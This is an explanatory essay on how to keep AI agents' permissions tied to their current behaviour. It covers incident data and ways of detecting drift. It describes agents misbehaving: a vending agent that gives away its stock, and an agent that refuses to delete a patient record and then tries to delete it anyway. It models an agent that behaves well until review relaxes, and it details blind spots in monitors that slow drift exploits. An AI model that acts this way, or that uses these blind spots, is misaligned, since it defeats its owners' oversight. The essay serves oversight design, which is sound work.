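The Carnegie Mellon study that reported on Kiro also gives some idea of how these changes appear outside the laboratory. Wang and colleagues collected 695 public incidents from two databases and sorted them by what went wrong between people and the agent. They counted an incident as low autonomy if the user took part at each step and high autonomy if the agent took the lead.

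| What went wrong | All incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| Overextended authority | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| Whole collection | 695 | 453 | 242 |

Accumulated drift occurs when an agent's behaviour moves away from its intended role or the user's wishes over repeated interactions. The clearest case at high autonomy is a Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks with the goal of making a profit. Customers kept persuading it to lower prices and hand out goods. It eventually set prices to zero, gave away its stock and bought items including a live fish, and the business went broke. The owner could not have recognised from any single discount that the agent had stopped working towards a profit.

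With overextended authority, permission given for one purpose carries over into another. For example, Microsoft's Copilot could still return material from more than 20,000 GitHub repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. This happened because Copilot still had stored copies, not because its behaviour had drifted.

Drift appears in 9.5% of the low-autonomy incidents and 5.4% of the high-autonomy ones, while overextended authority appears in 3.5% and 11.6%. These are shares of reported failures, so dividing one by another doesn't show how much more likely a failure is at either level of autonomy. Calculating a failure rate would require the total number of agents in use or the hours they worked, including the work that went well, and nobody has that figure. Reporting is also uneven. Journalists are more likely to cover an agent that bankrupts a vending machine business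 than one that slowly gets worse at filing invoices, and companies may not disclose the failures they catch themselves.

The comparison between autonomy levels has further problems. The incidents run from 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent, so comparing the two columns also means comparing older systems with newer ones. One incident can count under several headings. When the researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests the search missed more than 200. The collection is good evidence that both problems occur at both levels of autonomy, but it doesn't show which level is safer.

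### One log, three explanations

Suppose the vending agent's log shows two weeks of sensible sales and then a growing number of free snacks. The agent may have drifted without intending to lose money, because each discount in its history made the next seem normal. An outsider may have corrupted it, for example by planting a false message from the owner in a supplier's email. Or the agent may have wanted from the beginning to give the stock away, and waited until the owner stopped checking its prices.

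The documented case doesn't fit clearly into any of these categories. Wang and colleagues classify it as drift, but the customers pushed the agent in a direction that suited them. Conversations involving ordinary persuasion can look similar to those involving a deliberate attack.

An agent's stated intentions may not reliably predict what it does. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, asked agents to delete a patient's record "just for fun". In one run the agent refused, calling the request unethical and illegal, then repeatedly read the patient database and tried to run code that would remove the record. The study used only four tasks and seven older models, so it shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often.

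The right response depends on why the agent's behavior changed. Clearing its memory may fix an agent that drifted, and blocking the source of the false messages may protect one that an outsider corrupted. Neither would help with an agent that was waiting to be trusted before it misbehaved.

### Why a bad agent would behave well

Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), an economics paper, explains why an untrustworthy party might build a good record. A decision-maker relies on an adviser for several periods without knowing whether the adviser is a friend, who wants the same results, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. After each decision, the decision-maker learns whether the advice was true. A friend always tells the truth, so a single lie permanently exposes an enemy.

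An enemy therefore has to choose its moment. If a lie today would gain it g, and keeping the decision-maker's trust for later is worth V, it tells the truth as long as

g < V

It gives good advice on small matters and lies when the stakes are high enough to justify losing its reputation.

The decision-maker can learn from good advice only if an enemy might have lied. Let p be the decision-maker's current probability that the adviser is a friend, and h the probability that an enemy would tell the truth this time. After a true report, the new probability is

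p / (p + (1 − p) × h)

If p, the probability that an agent is not an enemy, is 0.8 and an enemy would lie half the time, one true report raises p to about 0.89. If the stakes are so low that an enemy would certainly tell the truth (h = 1), p stays at 0.8 however many true reports follow.

Promotion schemes fit this model uncomfortably well because they test an agent on work where misconduct would gain it little, and reward good conduct with wider permissions, which raises V. The enemy in the model also does real good while it waits, so an owner who reviews its work will find most of it useful.

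Sobel's enemy plans ahead, and it is unclear how many current agents could sustain such a plan across separate tasks. They may not need to, because an agent that misbehaves only when it sees a live database and no reviewer will appear in a log to have been waiting for an opportunity, even if it remembers nothing from one task to the next.

The enemy in Sobel's model can lie only once, but a badly designed trust score allows repeated abuse. Researchers who study trust in computer networks call this an on-off attack. In some wireless networks, devices send messages through their neighbours and score each neighbour on how reliably it forwards them. If a device trusts any neighbour that forwarded at least 90 of its last 100 messages, a malicious neighbour can discard 10 in every 100 indefinitely, and it can choose the 10 that matter most.

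One defence is to make trust slower to regain than to lose, as AgentCap does, but an honest device that has a temporary fault then also regains trust slowly.

### Which changes give warning

Gradual drift can leave a trend in an agent's records. The vending agent's average price must have fallen well before the business failed, and anyone who plotted it weekly could have seen the decline. The programmer might see more corrections, or replies on subjects the agent used to leave alone. An agent that is deliberately waiting produces no such trend, because until it acts it behaves as a good agent would. If both agents would have produced the same records, studying those records more closely won't show which agent it is.

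Gradual drift may be visible only to someone who looks at a whole run. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, He, Wang and Zhang (2026) built examples in which every action used a legitimate tool but the agent gradually left its assigned task. They tried nine ways of scoring individual steps with three models. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation, the best pairing of method and model reached 73.5%. When a model instead judged each whole run on whether the agent had stayed within its role, its goal and the available evidence, the scores were between 97% and 99%. These results suggest that someone who approves each action separately can easily miss the overall change, although scores on real logs could be lower because the examples were constructed.

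A monitor may also adjust to the drift it is supposed to detect. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes monitors that compare an agent's recent behaviour with a baseline that updates over time, and cites a finding that these monitors detect drift faster than fixed thresholds. Such a baseline is useful when the work changes. But suppose the programmer's correction rate rises by one percentage point a week, and her monitor raises an alarm when the rate is five points above the average of the previous four weeks. The gap stays at 2.5 points, so the alarm never sounds, even after the rate has risen by 20 points. A monitor that compared each week's rate with the rate at promotion would raise the alarm in week five.

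Other changes happen too suddenly to show up as a trend. The refund agent went from stable to unsafe between two tests, and replacing a model can change an agent's behaviour from one call to the next. In these cases the owner gets more warning from tracking the events that can cause a change than from watching the agent's behaviour. She can ask to be told about model updates, keep a list of installed tools and check what the agent saves. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines which memories an assistant has retrieved before it answers. In their two invented offices, it caught 97% to 98% of the violations that memory caused, but it also raised many false alarms.

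An owner can sometimes detect an agent that is waiting for checks to stop before it acts. The agent may misjudge the timing and act while someone is still checking, or it may record its plan in a note or in reasoning that the owner can read. A more capable agent would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

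## What a clean record proves, and how long a drifting agent keeps its permissions

Suppose the programmer has checked 300 of her agent's replies to bug reports and found nothing wrong. The agent may never fail, or it may fail so rarely that she hasn't seen it yet. A short calculation shows how high its failure rate could still be.

Let p be the probability that the agent fails at any one task. If tasks are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances at another, the probability of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest p still allowed satisfies

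(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If an agent completes 300 tasks without a failure, the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 1% on its failure rate, because an agent that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of producing that record. An agent that fails on 1 in 200 tasks on average would have a 22% chance of producing it, so the record doesn't rule out that failure rate.

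In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. A series of operations without a complication limits how common that complication can be, but doesn't show that it will never happen.

The table shows how many clean tasks the programmer would need to support lower rates, if her agent does 50 tasks a week and she reviews them all.

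| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tasks needed | Time at 50 tasks a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 14 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 11.5 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 115 years |

The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure does. A 1% rate is probably good enough if failures are clumsy replies to bug reports. If a failure means deleting the production database, even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would delete it about every 20 weeks. A clean record can therefore justify minor permissions fairly quickly, but a record long enough to justify the most dangerous ones would take longer to build than anyone will wait.

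### Why more testing doesn't close the gap

Engineers met this problem long before there were AI agents. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight, and asked how much a test without failures can prove. They started from an observer with no prior view of the failure rate. If the software has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

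t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After 300 clean tasks, the programmer's agent has an even chance of completing the next 300 cleanly. She can be 95% confident only that the next 15 or so will be clean. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, a tester would first have to watch the system run that long without failure, which would take about 114,000 years.

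An observer with good reason to expect reliability can start from a stronger belief, but then the test adds very little to their confidence. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of software that should typically run for a million hours before failing but can be tested for only a thousand. Before the test began, the observer would already have to be almost certain that the software would meet that target.

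The maker's past success doesn't provide that belief either. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, the same kind of reasoning puts the chance of another success at

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If nine models from one provider have all proved safe enough for some permission, the chance that the tenth is also safe enough is 10/11, or about 91%. Even that figure assumes the tenth model resembles the other nine, and Littlewood and Strigini expect such assumptions to fail often for software.

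Fixing failures makes a program more reliable, but with diminishing returns. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The common faults appear first, and fixing them leaves the rare ones. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program has to rest partly on a new period of running without failures. The same applies when a programmer edits her agent's instructions after every bad reply.

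In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that computers now let engineers simulate far more operation than before. They say the doubt then moves to whether the simulation and the program that judges its results can be trusted. They also reject the common reading that their earlier work set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. An agent's developer could run 30,000 simulated tasks in a few days, but the results would count as evidence only if the tasks resembled real ones, the checker recognised every failure, and the agent behaved as it would outside a test.

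### What the rule of three assumes

The first assumption is that neither the agent nor its tasks will change. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. An agent's memories, model, tools and tasks can all change after promotion, as the previous section described. If the provider replaced the model after most of the 300 replies, those replies are evidence about a different agent. The programmer should restart her count from the day of the update. If the agent has done only 20 clean tasks since then, the upper bound on its failure rate is 14%.

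The tasks also have to be independent. If 200 of the 300 bug reports were about the same broken login page, the agent may have solved one problem and repeated its answer 199 times.

Next, somebody has to notice the failures. If a reviewer catches only a share c of them, the bound becomes

p ≈ 3 / (c × n)

If reviewers catch only one failure in five (c = 0.2), 300 apparently clean tasks support a failure rate below 5%, rather than below 1%. Reviewers can find it hard to recognise that their own catch rate is low. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes an obvious failure, and sometimes a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily found the obvious failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident, because they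 ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem. The failures such reviewers record will mostly be obvious ones.

Better displays may not fix this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People who read the usual log of its steps missed small errors with large effects. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions made people faster at finding errors and more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

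A second model can review the agent's work, but Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that models trained on similar data will tend to make the same mistakes and overlook them too. Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing a checker's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on independently planted errors. If a checker misses 10% of planted errors and the ratio is 3, it misses 30% of the agent's real errors, so a test with planted errors alone would make it look much better than it is. Ghanem cites two preprints in which programs written by different models failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, but acknowledges that it is still a hypothesis that models that write, defend and test software also fail together.

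The last assumption is the hardest to defend for a promotion scheme, because behaviour under narrow permissions has to predict behaviour under wide ones. A task counts as evidence only if the agent had a chance to fail in the relevant way. Suppose 6 of the 300 bug reports asked for another customer's details, and the agent refused each time. The programmer has only 6 clean trials for that kind of request, and the exact calculation allows a failure rate as high as 39%. If the agent has never had permission to delete anything, she has no trials of how it uses that permission. An agent like the enemy in Sobel's model, which behaves well until the stakes are high enough, would produce the same 300 clean replies as a trustworthy agent.

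Keeping a separate record for each skill solves part of this problem. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to a trading agent, which may earn permission to trade small amounts of a few easily sold assets but remain barred from borrowing to trade or transferring funds. The owner still needs other evidence before she grants a new kind of permission.

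### A drift with a long record behind it

Suppose now that the programmer has reviewed 1,000 of the agent's tasks and found 5 failures, a rate of 0.5%. An update to the model then raises the failure rate to 5%. Her rule demotes the agent when its lifetime failure rate passes 2%. After m more reviewed tasks, she can expect that rate to be

(5 + 0.05m) / (1,000 + m)

It reaches 2% when m is 500. About 25 of those 500 tasks will have failed, which makes 30 failures in 1,500.

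If promotion cut her review to one task in ten, the agent completes 5,000 tasks by the time she has reviewed 500. At 50 tasks a week, that takes almost two years. About 250 of the 5,000 tasks fail, and she sees about 25 of those failures. All 250 take effect because the promoted agent acts before anyone reads its work. Before promotion, she approved each reply before it was sent, so she could have stopped every bad one if she was careful.

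The general formula shows what causes the delay. Let n be the number of tasks reviewed before the drift, r₀ the old failure rate, r₁ the new one, τ the limit and s the share of tasks that somebody reviews. Then

tasks before demotion ≈ n × (τ − r₀) / ((r₁ − τ) × s)

The delay is proportional to n, so an agent with a longer good record keeps its permissions for longer after it drifts. With 4,000 reviewed tasks behind it, the same agent would complete 20,000 more before demotion. If the new failure rate is 2% or less, the lifetime rate never passes the limit, even though the agent may be failing four times as often as before.

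A rule based on the last 100 reviewed tasks reacts much sooner, because each new task pushes an old one out. After m tasks the expected rate in the window is

(0.05m + 0.005 × (100 − m)) / 100

which passes 2% after about 34 reviewed tasks.

| Rule | Reviewed tasks before demotion | Failures if she reviews every task | Tasks and failures if she reviews one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime rate above 2% | 500 | 25 | 5,000 tasks, 250 failures |
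| Rate in last 100 reviewed tasks above 2% | 34 | 2 | 340 tasks, 17 failures |

These figures show when the expected failure rate crosses the limit, but individual cases will vary. Failures come in whole numbers, so the window must contain three before its rate passes 2%, which takes roughly 60 reviewed tasks on average. The shorter window also causes some false alarms, because an agent that still fails only 0.5% of the time will have three or more failures in about 1.4% of separate 100-task windows.

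Between the update and the demotion, the agent has excess authority, meaning authority its current behaviour would no longer earn. Under the lifetime rule with reduced review, the excess lasts for 5,000 tasks.

### A policy that reacts only to sharp falls

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, measured excess authority directly in a simulation. Their policy takes three numbers between 0 and 1, which some other system would have to supply. They are the current trust in the agent (T), the stability of its behaviour (S) and the risk in its surroundings (R). It combines them into a readiness score:

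g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R

The score corresponds to one of six levels of authority, numbered 0 to 5, with boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. For example, an agent with T = 0.70, S = 0.75 and R = 0.20 scores 0.535, which supports level 3.

The level an agent actually holds can differ from the one its score supports. At each interval the policy takes the first of these steps that applies:

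1. If the score has fallen by more than 0.10 since the previous interval, the policy immediately lowers the agent to the level its new score supports.
2. If the score is at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's present level, the policy adds one to a counter. After three such intervals in a row, the agent moves up one level.
3. Otherwise, the agent keeps its level and the counter returns to zero.

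The design makes authority slow to gain and quick to lose after a sudden drop in score, but an agent whose score declines gradually can keep its permissions. If the score of 0.535 suddenly falls by 0.308, the average decline in the simulation, it reaches 0.227 and the agent drops from level 3 to level 1 at once. If the same decline is spread evenly over 20 intervals, each step is only about 0.015. The first rule never applies because no single fall exceeds 0.10, and the second doesn't apply because the score is going down. The third rule therefore applies every time, and the agent still holds level 3 when its score supports only level 1. This happens because the policy never compares the score with the minimum for the agent's current level.

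Shihab and colleagues ran 100 simulated histories of 100 intervals each, with a decline starting at interval 40 and a recovery at interval 60. They compared the policy with a fixed level and with a symmetric rule, which needs three readings in a row to move an agent up or down. The table shows how many of the 20 intervals between decline and recovery the agent spent, on average, with more authority than its score supported.

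| Policy | Sudden decline | Spread over 5 intervals | Over 10 | Over 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | 19.85 | 19.05 | 17.89 | 15.41 |
| Symmetric rule | 9.79 | 10.12 | 10.28 | 9.85 |
| Trust-responsive policy | 0.81 | 18.92 | 18.15 | 15.89 |

The policy does very well when the decline is sudden. When the decline takes 5 intervals, the policy lowers the level in only 4 of the 100 histories, those in which one fall happened to exceed 0.10. When the decline takes 10 or 20 intervals, the policy never lowers any agent's level, and it ends up slightly worse than a fixed level because it promoted a few agents just before the decline. Shihab and colleagues had predicted that the excess would grow as the decline got longer. Instead it shrinks somewhat, but only because the score takes longer to fall below the level the agent holds.

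A more sensitive trigger would catch more of these cases, but not all of them. A smooth fall of 0.3 over N intervals has steps of 0.3/N, so for any threshold, a large enough N keeps every step below it. The monitor in the previous section whose baseline kept adjusting to a rising correction rate had the same flaw.

All the results come from synthetic signals. Shihab and colleagues ran no agent, and their six levels carry no actual permissions. They also measured excess authority against the policy's own score, so the figures reflect how well each policy follows that score, not how much harm it prevents. The finding that a slow decline never lowers the level is more reliable than the exact figures because it follows from the rules.

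Shihab and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis in which they constructed different histories that ended in the same present condition. The agents' levels differed in all 50 conditions tested, by as many as three. At a score of 0.536, one agent held level 0 and another held level 3 solely because of their different histories. An owner who saw only the levels would trust the second agent far more, although the system assessed the two identically.

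The scheme from Larsen and Moghaddam may have a similar weakness, since the only automatic demotion it specifies follows a severe regression.

### Why drift costs more after promotion

Under graduated permissions, drift can do more damage after an agent is promoted than before. Suppose the same drift, from 0.5% to 5%, happens when the agent has only 200 reviewed tasks and the programmer still approves each reply. The lifetime rule catches it after 100 more tasks. About 5 of those replies are bad, and she has a chance to stop each one. If the same drift happens after promotion, with 1,000 tasks on record and one in ten reviewed, about 250 bad replies go out before the rule catches it.

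Each failure probably does more harm as well, because promotion lets the agent do more. In the first section's bound, harm ≤ r × T × L, promotion raises L by widening what one call can do. It also raises T, because old evidence outweighs new evidence and fewer people are looking. The agent therefore has the most authority when its old record counts most and review is thinnest. The cases of overextended authority that Wang and colleagues collected show a similar pattern, since nobody had renewed or narrowed the grant when conditions changed.

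An owner may also find it difficult to decide how much review to remove, because a failure rate alone may not show how much review an agent needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

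### What success does to reviewers

People may also become less careful in the reviews they still do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their work, so the quality of most demotion decisions would depend on how well people keep checking.

The largest field study so far, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), covers code that agents submitted to public GitHub projects in 2025. It followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten such submissions, for a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Between the early and late halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first tenth of people's reviews and the last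 tenth.

The approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so greater leniency toward everyone doesn't explain the trend. The typical size of agents' submissions hardly changed, so smaller submissions don't explain it either. Reviewers' median response time rose from 3.9 hours in the early half of the period to 13.5 hours in the late half. Yu and colleagues think submissions waited in longer queues and people spent less time reading them.

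They conclude that habit and workload explain the pattern better than justified trust does, because a reviewer who had learned to trust good code would still inspect it just as closely. But I expect better code to attract fewer comments too, which weakens their argument.

Yu and colleagues did not measure whether the agents' code improved, and all four agents they compared received updates that year. The study shows that scrutiny declined, but not how much of the decline was a mistake.

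Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment, and one explained, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they noticed the lapse only when something went visibly wrong, such as an AI citing an article that didn't exist, and a long clean record removes those reminders. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also warns that human review can be overloaded long before any particular failure gets through.

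More training for reviewers is unlikely to be enough. Ghanem cites research on automation by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that this complacency affected experts as well as novices and persisted despite instruction. People became vigilant again when the automation's reliability varied. That supports planting known errors in an agent's output, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends. A reviewer who misses them can take a break or move to other work. A reviewer who stops asking for more information when the stakes rise has probably stopped reviewing.

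Even a moderate loss of attention has a large effect in the worked example. Suppose the programmer now catches only half of the failures among the tasks she reviews. She records a failure rate of 2.5% when the true rate is 5%, and the lifetime rule needs

1,000 × (0.02 − 0.005) / (0.025 − 0.02) = 3,000

reviewed tasks instead of 500. At one task in ten, that is 30,000 tasks and 1,500 failures. Halving her attention has multiplied the delay by six. If she catches 40% or less, the recorded rate never passes 2% and the agent keeps its permissions indefinitely. The window of 100 is less fragile, since its expected rate passes the limit after about 75 reviewed tasks instead of 34 when she catches half.

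### Whether the fault lies in graduation itself

A defender of earned autonomy can reply that these are faults in particular rules, since no scheme has to use a lifetime average or wait for a sharp fall. In the simulation, the symmetric rule lowered agents' levels under nearly every gradual decline, though it started later when the decline was slower. Weber and Taneja base demotion on recent windows, so the 1,000 old tasks would not dilute the new failures. When quality drops because the agent has got worse, their design also calls for more frequent review, reversing the reduction that came with promotion. Under *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, expired or inapplicable evidence cannot support a promotion, and demotion may be faster than promotion.

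Fixed permissions have problems too. A company that grants wide permissions on the first day takes the same risk with no record. If it reviews everything forever, its reviewers will approve hundreds of good outputs in a row and may stop reading them properly, as Anthropic's testers did over a long session.

The reply is right about most of the delay in the worked example. Replacing the lifetime average with a window cuts the delay from 5,000 tasks to 340 without changing the tiers or the amount of review. The delay is still 340 tasks rather than 34 because only one task in ten is reviewed. Less review is the main benefit of promotion, and no demotion rule can use evidence from tasks that nobody checked. Automatic checks like Yahoo's can replace only part of the lost review.

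Better rules also can't help when the first failure could do unacceptable harm. For that case, Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't depend on extremely reliable software. Guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry, for example, did not allow engineers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms. An owner can similarly rule out some permissions for an agent, such as access to the production database, however clean its record.

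## Keeping permissions tied to present behaviour

A promoted agent may get worse suddenly or gradually, or it may have waited until promotion to misbehave. No single fix handles all three problems, so an owner needs to know which ones each fix catches and what its drawbacks are.

### Demotion by level

Shihab and colleagues suggest a fallback for the simulated policy that missed slow declines. The fallback also compares the agent's score with what its level requires. They haven't evaluated it, but their rules are precise enough to work out an example.

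The earlier agent at level 3 has a score that falls evenly from 0.535 to 0.227 over 20 intervals. It drops below the minimum for level 3 in interval 3 and below the minimum for level 2 in interval 13. Under the original policy, the agent has too much authority for 18 intervals. If the fallback lowers it one level after three low readings in a row, the agent drops to level 2 in interval 5 and to level 1 in interval 15, so it has too much authority for only 4 intervals.

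Real scores fluctuate, so this fallback would sometimes demote a sound agent whose score is near a boundary. A margin prevents most of these mistakes but delays justified demotions. The symmetric rule in the simulation waits until the score is 0.05 below the boundary, which in this example would leave the agent with too much authority for 10 intervals.

The fallback catches slow drift, and the existing trigger catches sudden drift. Neither helps with an agent that is waiting for a chance to misbehave, because its score stays high until it acts.

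### Trust that expires

With expiring trust, an agent loses its tier unless recent evidence shows that it still deserves it, so no one has to prove that the agent has got worse.

One way to do this is to discount old results. Suppose a reviewed task loses half its weight each time the programmer reviews another 100. When her agent's failure rate rises from 0.5% to 5%, the discounted rate passes her 2% limit after about 58 reviewed tasks, compared with 500 for the lifetime rate. But the total weight of the record can never exceed about 145 tasks, so by the rule of three, even a record with no failures supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 2%. A longer half-life would let a clean record support a lower failure rate, but the discounted rate would rise more slowly when the agent got worse.

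The half-life should be measured in reviewed tasks, not days. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) warns that monitors with half-lives set in clock time can fail when an agent works faster or slower than their designers expected. With a one-week half-life, an agent that does 5,000 tasks a week would be judged on a hundred times as much evidence as one that does 50.

Permissions should expire on a set date, because a provider can replace an agent's model even while the agent is idle. Suppose the programmer's agent must requalify every three months by completing 50 replies without a failure while she approves each one. An agent whose failure rate has drifted to 5% would fail this test 92% of the time, but one whose rate is still only 0.5% would also fail it 22% of the time. An agent that is waiting for a chance to misbehave may recognise the test and behave well until it ends.

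More frequent tests would catch drift sooner, but people tire of them. Surapani and colleagues warn that users who get too many requests to renew authority end up granting broad, remembered approvals, which defeats the purpose of expiry.

### Detecting a change one task at a time

A change detector identifies when an agent's results stop resembling its earlier ones. One such detector, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), dates from 1954 and is common in quality control. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to monitor medical AI, recommends it for subtle, gradual changes.

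CUSUM keeps a running total of the evidence for a change. After each reviewed task, it adds the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of how many times likelier the result is after the change than before it. If the ratio for task k is ℓₖ, then, in the form that *Quickest Change Detection in Adaptive Censoring Sensor Networks* (2015) gives,

Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + ℓₖ)

starting from S₀ = 0. The total never falls below zero, so a long run of successes can't build up credit against later failures. The alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold h.

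For a change from 0.5% to 5%, the two possible additions are

failure: ln(0.05 / 0.005) ≈ 2.30

success: ln(0.95 / 0.995) ≈ −0.046

It takes 50 successes to cancel one failure. Once the agent has drifted, the total rises on average by

0.05 × 2.30 − 0.95 × 0.046 ≈ 0.071

for each reviewed task. According to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), the average number of tasks between false alarms is at least eʰ. A threshold of 6.9 therefore guarantees about 1,000, and the total reaches it after

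6.9 / 0.071 ≈ 97

reviewed tasks. If the programmer reviews one task in ten, the agent completes 970 tasks and about 49 of them fail. Under the lifetime rule, the figures were 5,000 and 250.

The guarantee is very conservative for these two failure rates. A direct calculation gives about 70,000 reviewed tasks between false alarms. The table compares the rules on the same basis, for an agent with 1,000 reviewed tasks before it drifts.

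| Rule | Reviewed tasks from drift to demotion | Reviewed tasks between false demotions |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime rate above 2% | 500 | Almost no false demotions |
| Three failures in the last 100 | About 60 | About 3,000 |
| CUSUM, threshold 4.6 | About 67 | About 8,000 |
| CUSUM, threshold 6.9 | About 97 | About 70,000 |

These figures assume that tasks are independent. If one broken login page causes five bad replies in a row, false alarms will be more common.

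CUSUM catches sudden drift, and also gradual drift, because it keeps comparing the agent with the same fixed rates. But it easily misses small changes. With these settings, the total tends to rise only if the failure rate is above about 2%. The programmer could set it to look for a rise from 0.5% to 1%, but it would then need more than 3,000 reviewed tasks. A better formula wouldn't help much, because as false alarms become rarer, CUSUM approaches a classical limit, cited in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), on how fast any method can detect a change. To detect small changes sooner, she would have to review more tasks or record more about each one than whether it failed.

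*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tests CUSUM alarms on language-model agents within single runs, using four kinds of deliberately introduced failure. This is some evidence that the method suits agents, but it doesn't show how well the method would guide demotions over months of work.

### Random review and planted errors

All these rules count reviewed tasks, so their speed depends on how much the programmer reviews. After promotion, she no longer approves each reply, but she can still measure the failure rate, for example by closely reading a random tenth of the replies in every tier, which takes 10 minutes a week. If a further promotion cut the sample to one in fifty, the CUSUM alarm would take about 4,850 tasks to go off, and about 240 failures would get through by then.

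The choice has to be random so that the agent can't predict which tasks she will read. If she reads a share s of all tasks and the agent misbehaves m times, the chance that she reads at least one of the bad ones is

1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

If a tenth of an agent's actions are reviewed at random, the chance of reviewing at least one bad action passes 90% after 22 bad actions. Random review can expose an agent that starts misbehaving after promotion and keeps doing it, but it gives little protection against a single disastrous action.

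Planted errors test how well the reviewer catches failures. If the programmer now catches only half of the failures she reads, CUSUM's detection delay rises from 97 reviewed tasks to about 320. Once planted errors reveal this, she can halve both failure rates in the formula to match what she is likely to record, which cuts the delay to about 195 tasks.

She would need many planted errors to measure her catch rate accurately. If she catches 10 of 20, the true rate could be from about 27% to 73%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, as Ghanem's work suggests. Weber and Taneja didn't test checks of this kind in their pilot.

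### Binding a tier to a version

The programmer can act before the agent fails. Drift often begins with a change to the model, prompt, tools or memory, so she can grant a tier for only one version of these. Any change then suspends the tier until she has reassessed the agent.

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, describes a certificate that names an agent's model and contains a hash of its tools. Software compares the hash with the agent's current tools at each request and refuses access if they differ. An agent certified to write and test code would lose access if it installed a web browser. In tests on groups of 5 to 20 agents, the system detected all seven kinds of attack Zhou tried and raised no false alarms. *Anumati* (2026) proposes a similar fingerprint that also covers the system prompt and settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies.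 Each service decides how strict to be, so a financial service might reassess an agent after any change.

A fingerprint can't reveal a change that the owner can't see. For a closed-source tool, Zhou's hash covers only the public description, so the supplier can change the code behind it without changing the hash. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how developers noticed in March 2023 that GPT-4 was following instructions differently, although OpenAI had announced no update. No monitoring alert had fired, and the change came to light after about 168 hours through posts on a developer forum.

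As a check on the model itself, Zhou suggests rerunning recorded tasks and comparing the outputs. If n reruns all match, the probability that the present model would produce a different result is, with 95% confidence, at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is the exact form of the rule of three. After 300 matching reruns, it is about 1%. But models differ widely in how consistently they repeat themselves, so this works better for some agents than for others.

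Reassessing an agent after every trivial change would take too much time. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes that each grant list the kinds of change under which it stays valid. Any other change suspends the grant, even if the agent asks for nothing new. A new stage of work counts as a relevant change, because an agent that moves from testing code to releasing it can do more damage even if the agent itself is the same. The proposal is a formal model, so how well owners would write such lists is still unknown.

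### When memory changes every day

Zhou leaves memory out of the hash, so an agent can save notes without losing its certificate. But this means the hash doesn't detect changes in memory, which are one of the best-documented causes of drift. The medical assistant that revealed one patient's details to another, for example, had the same model and tools throughout.

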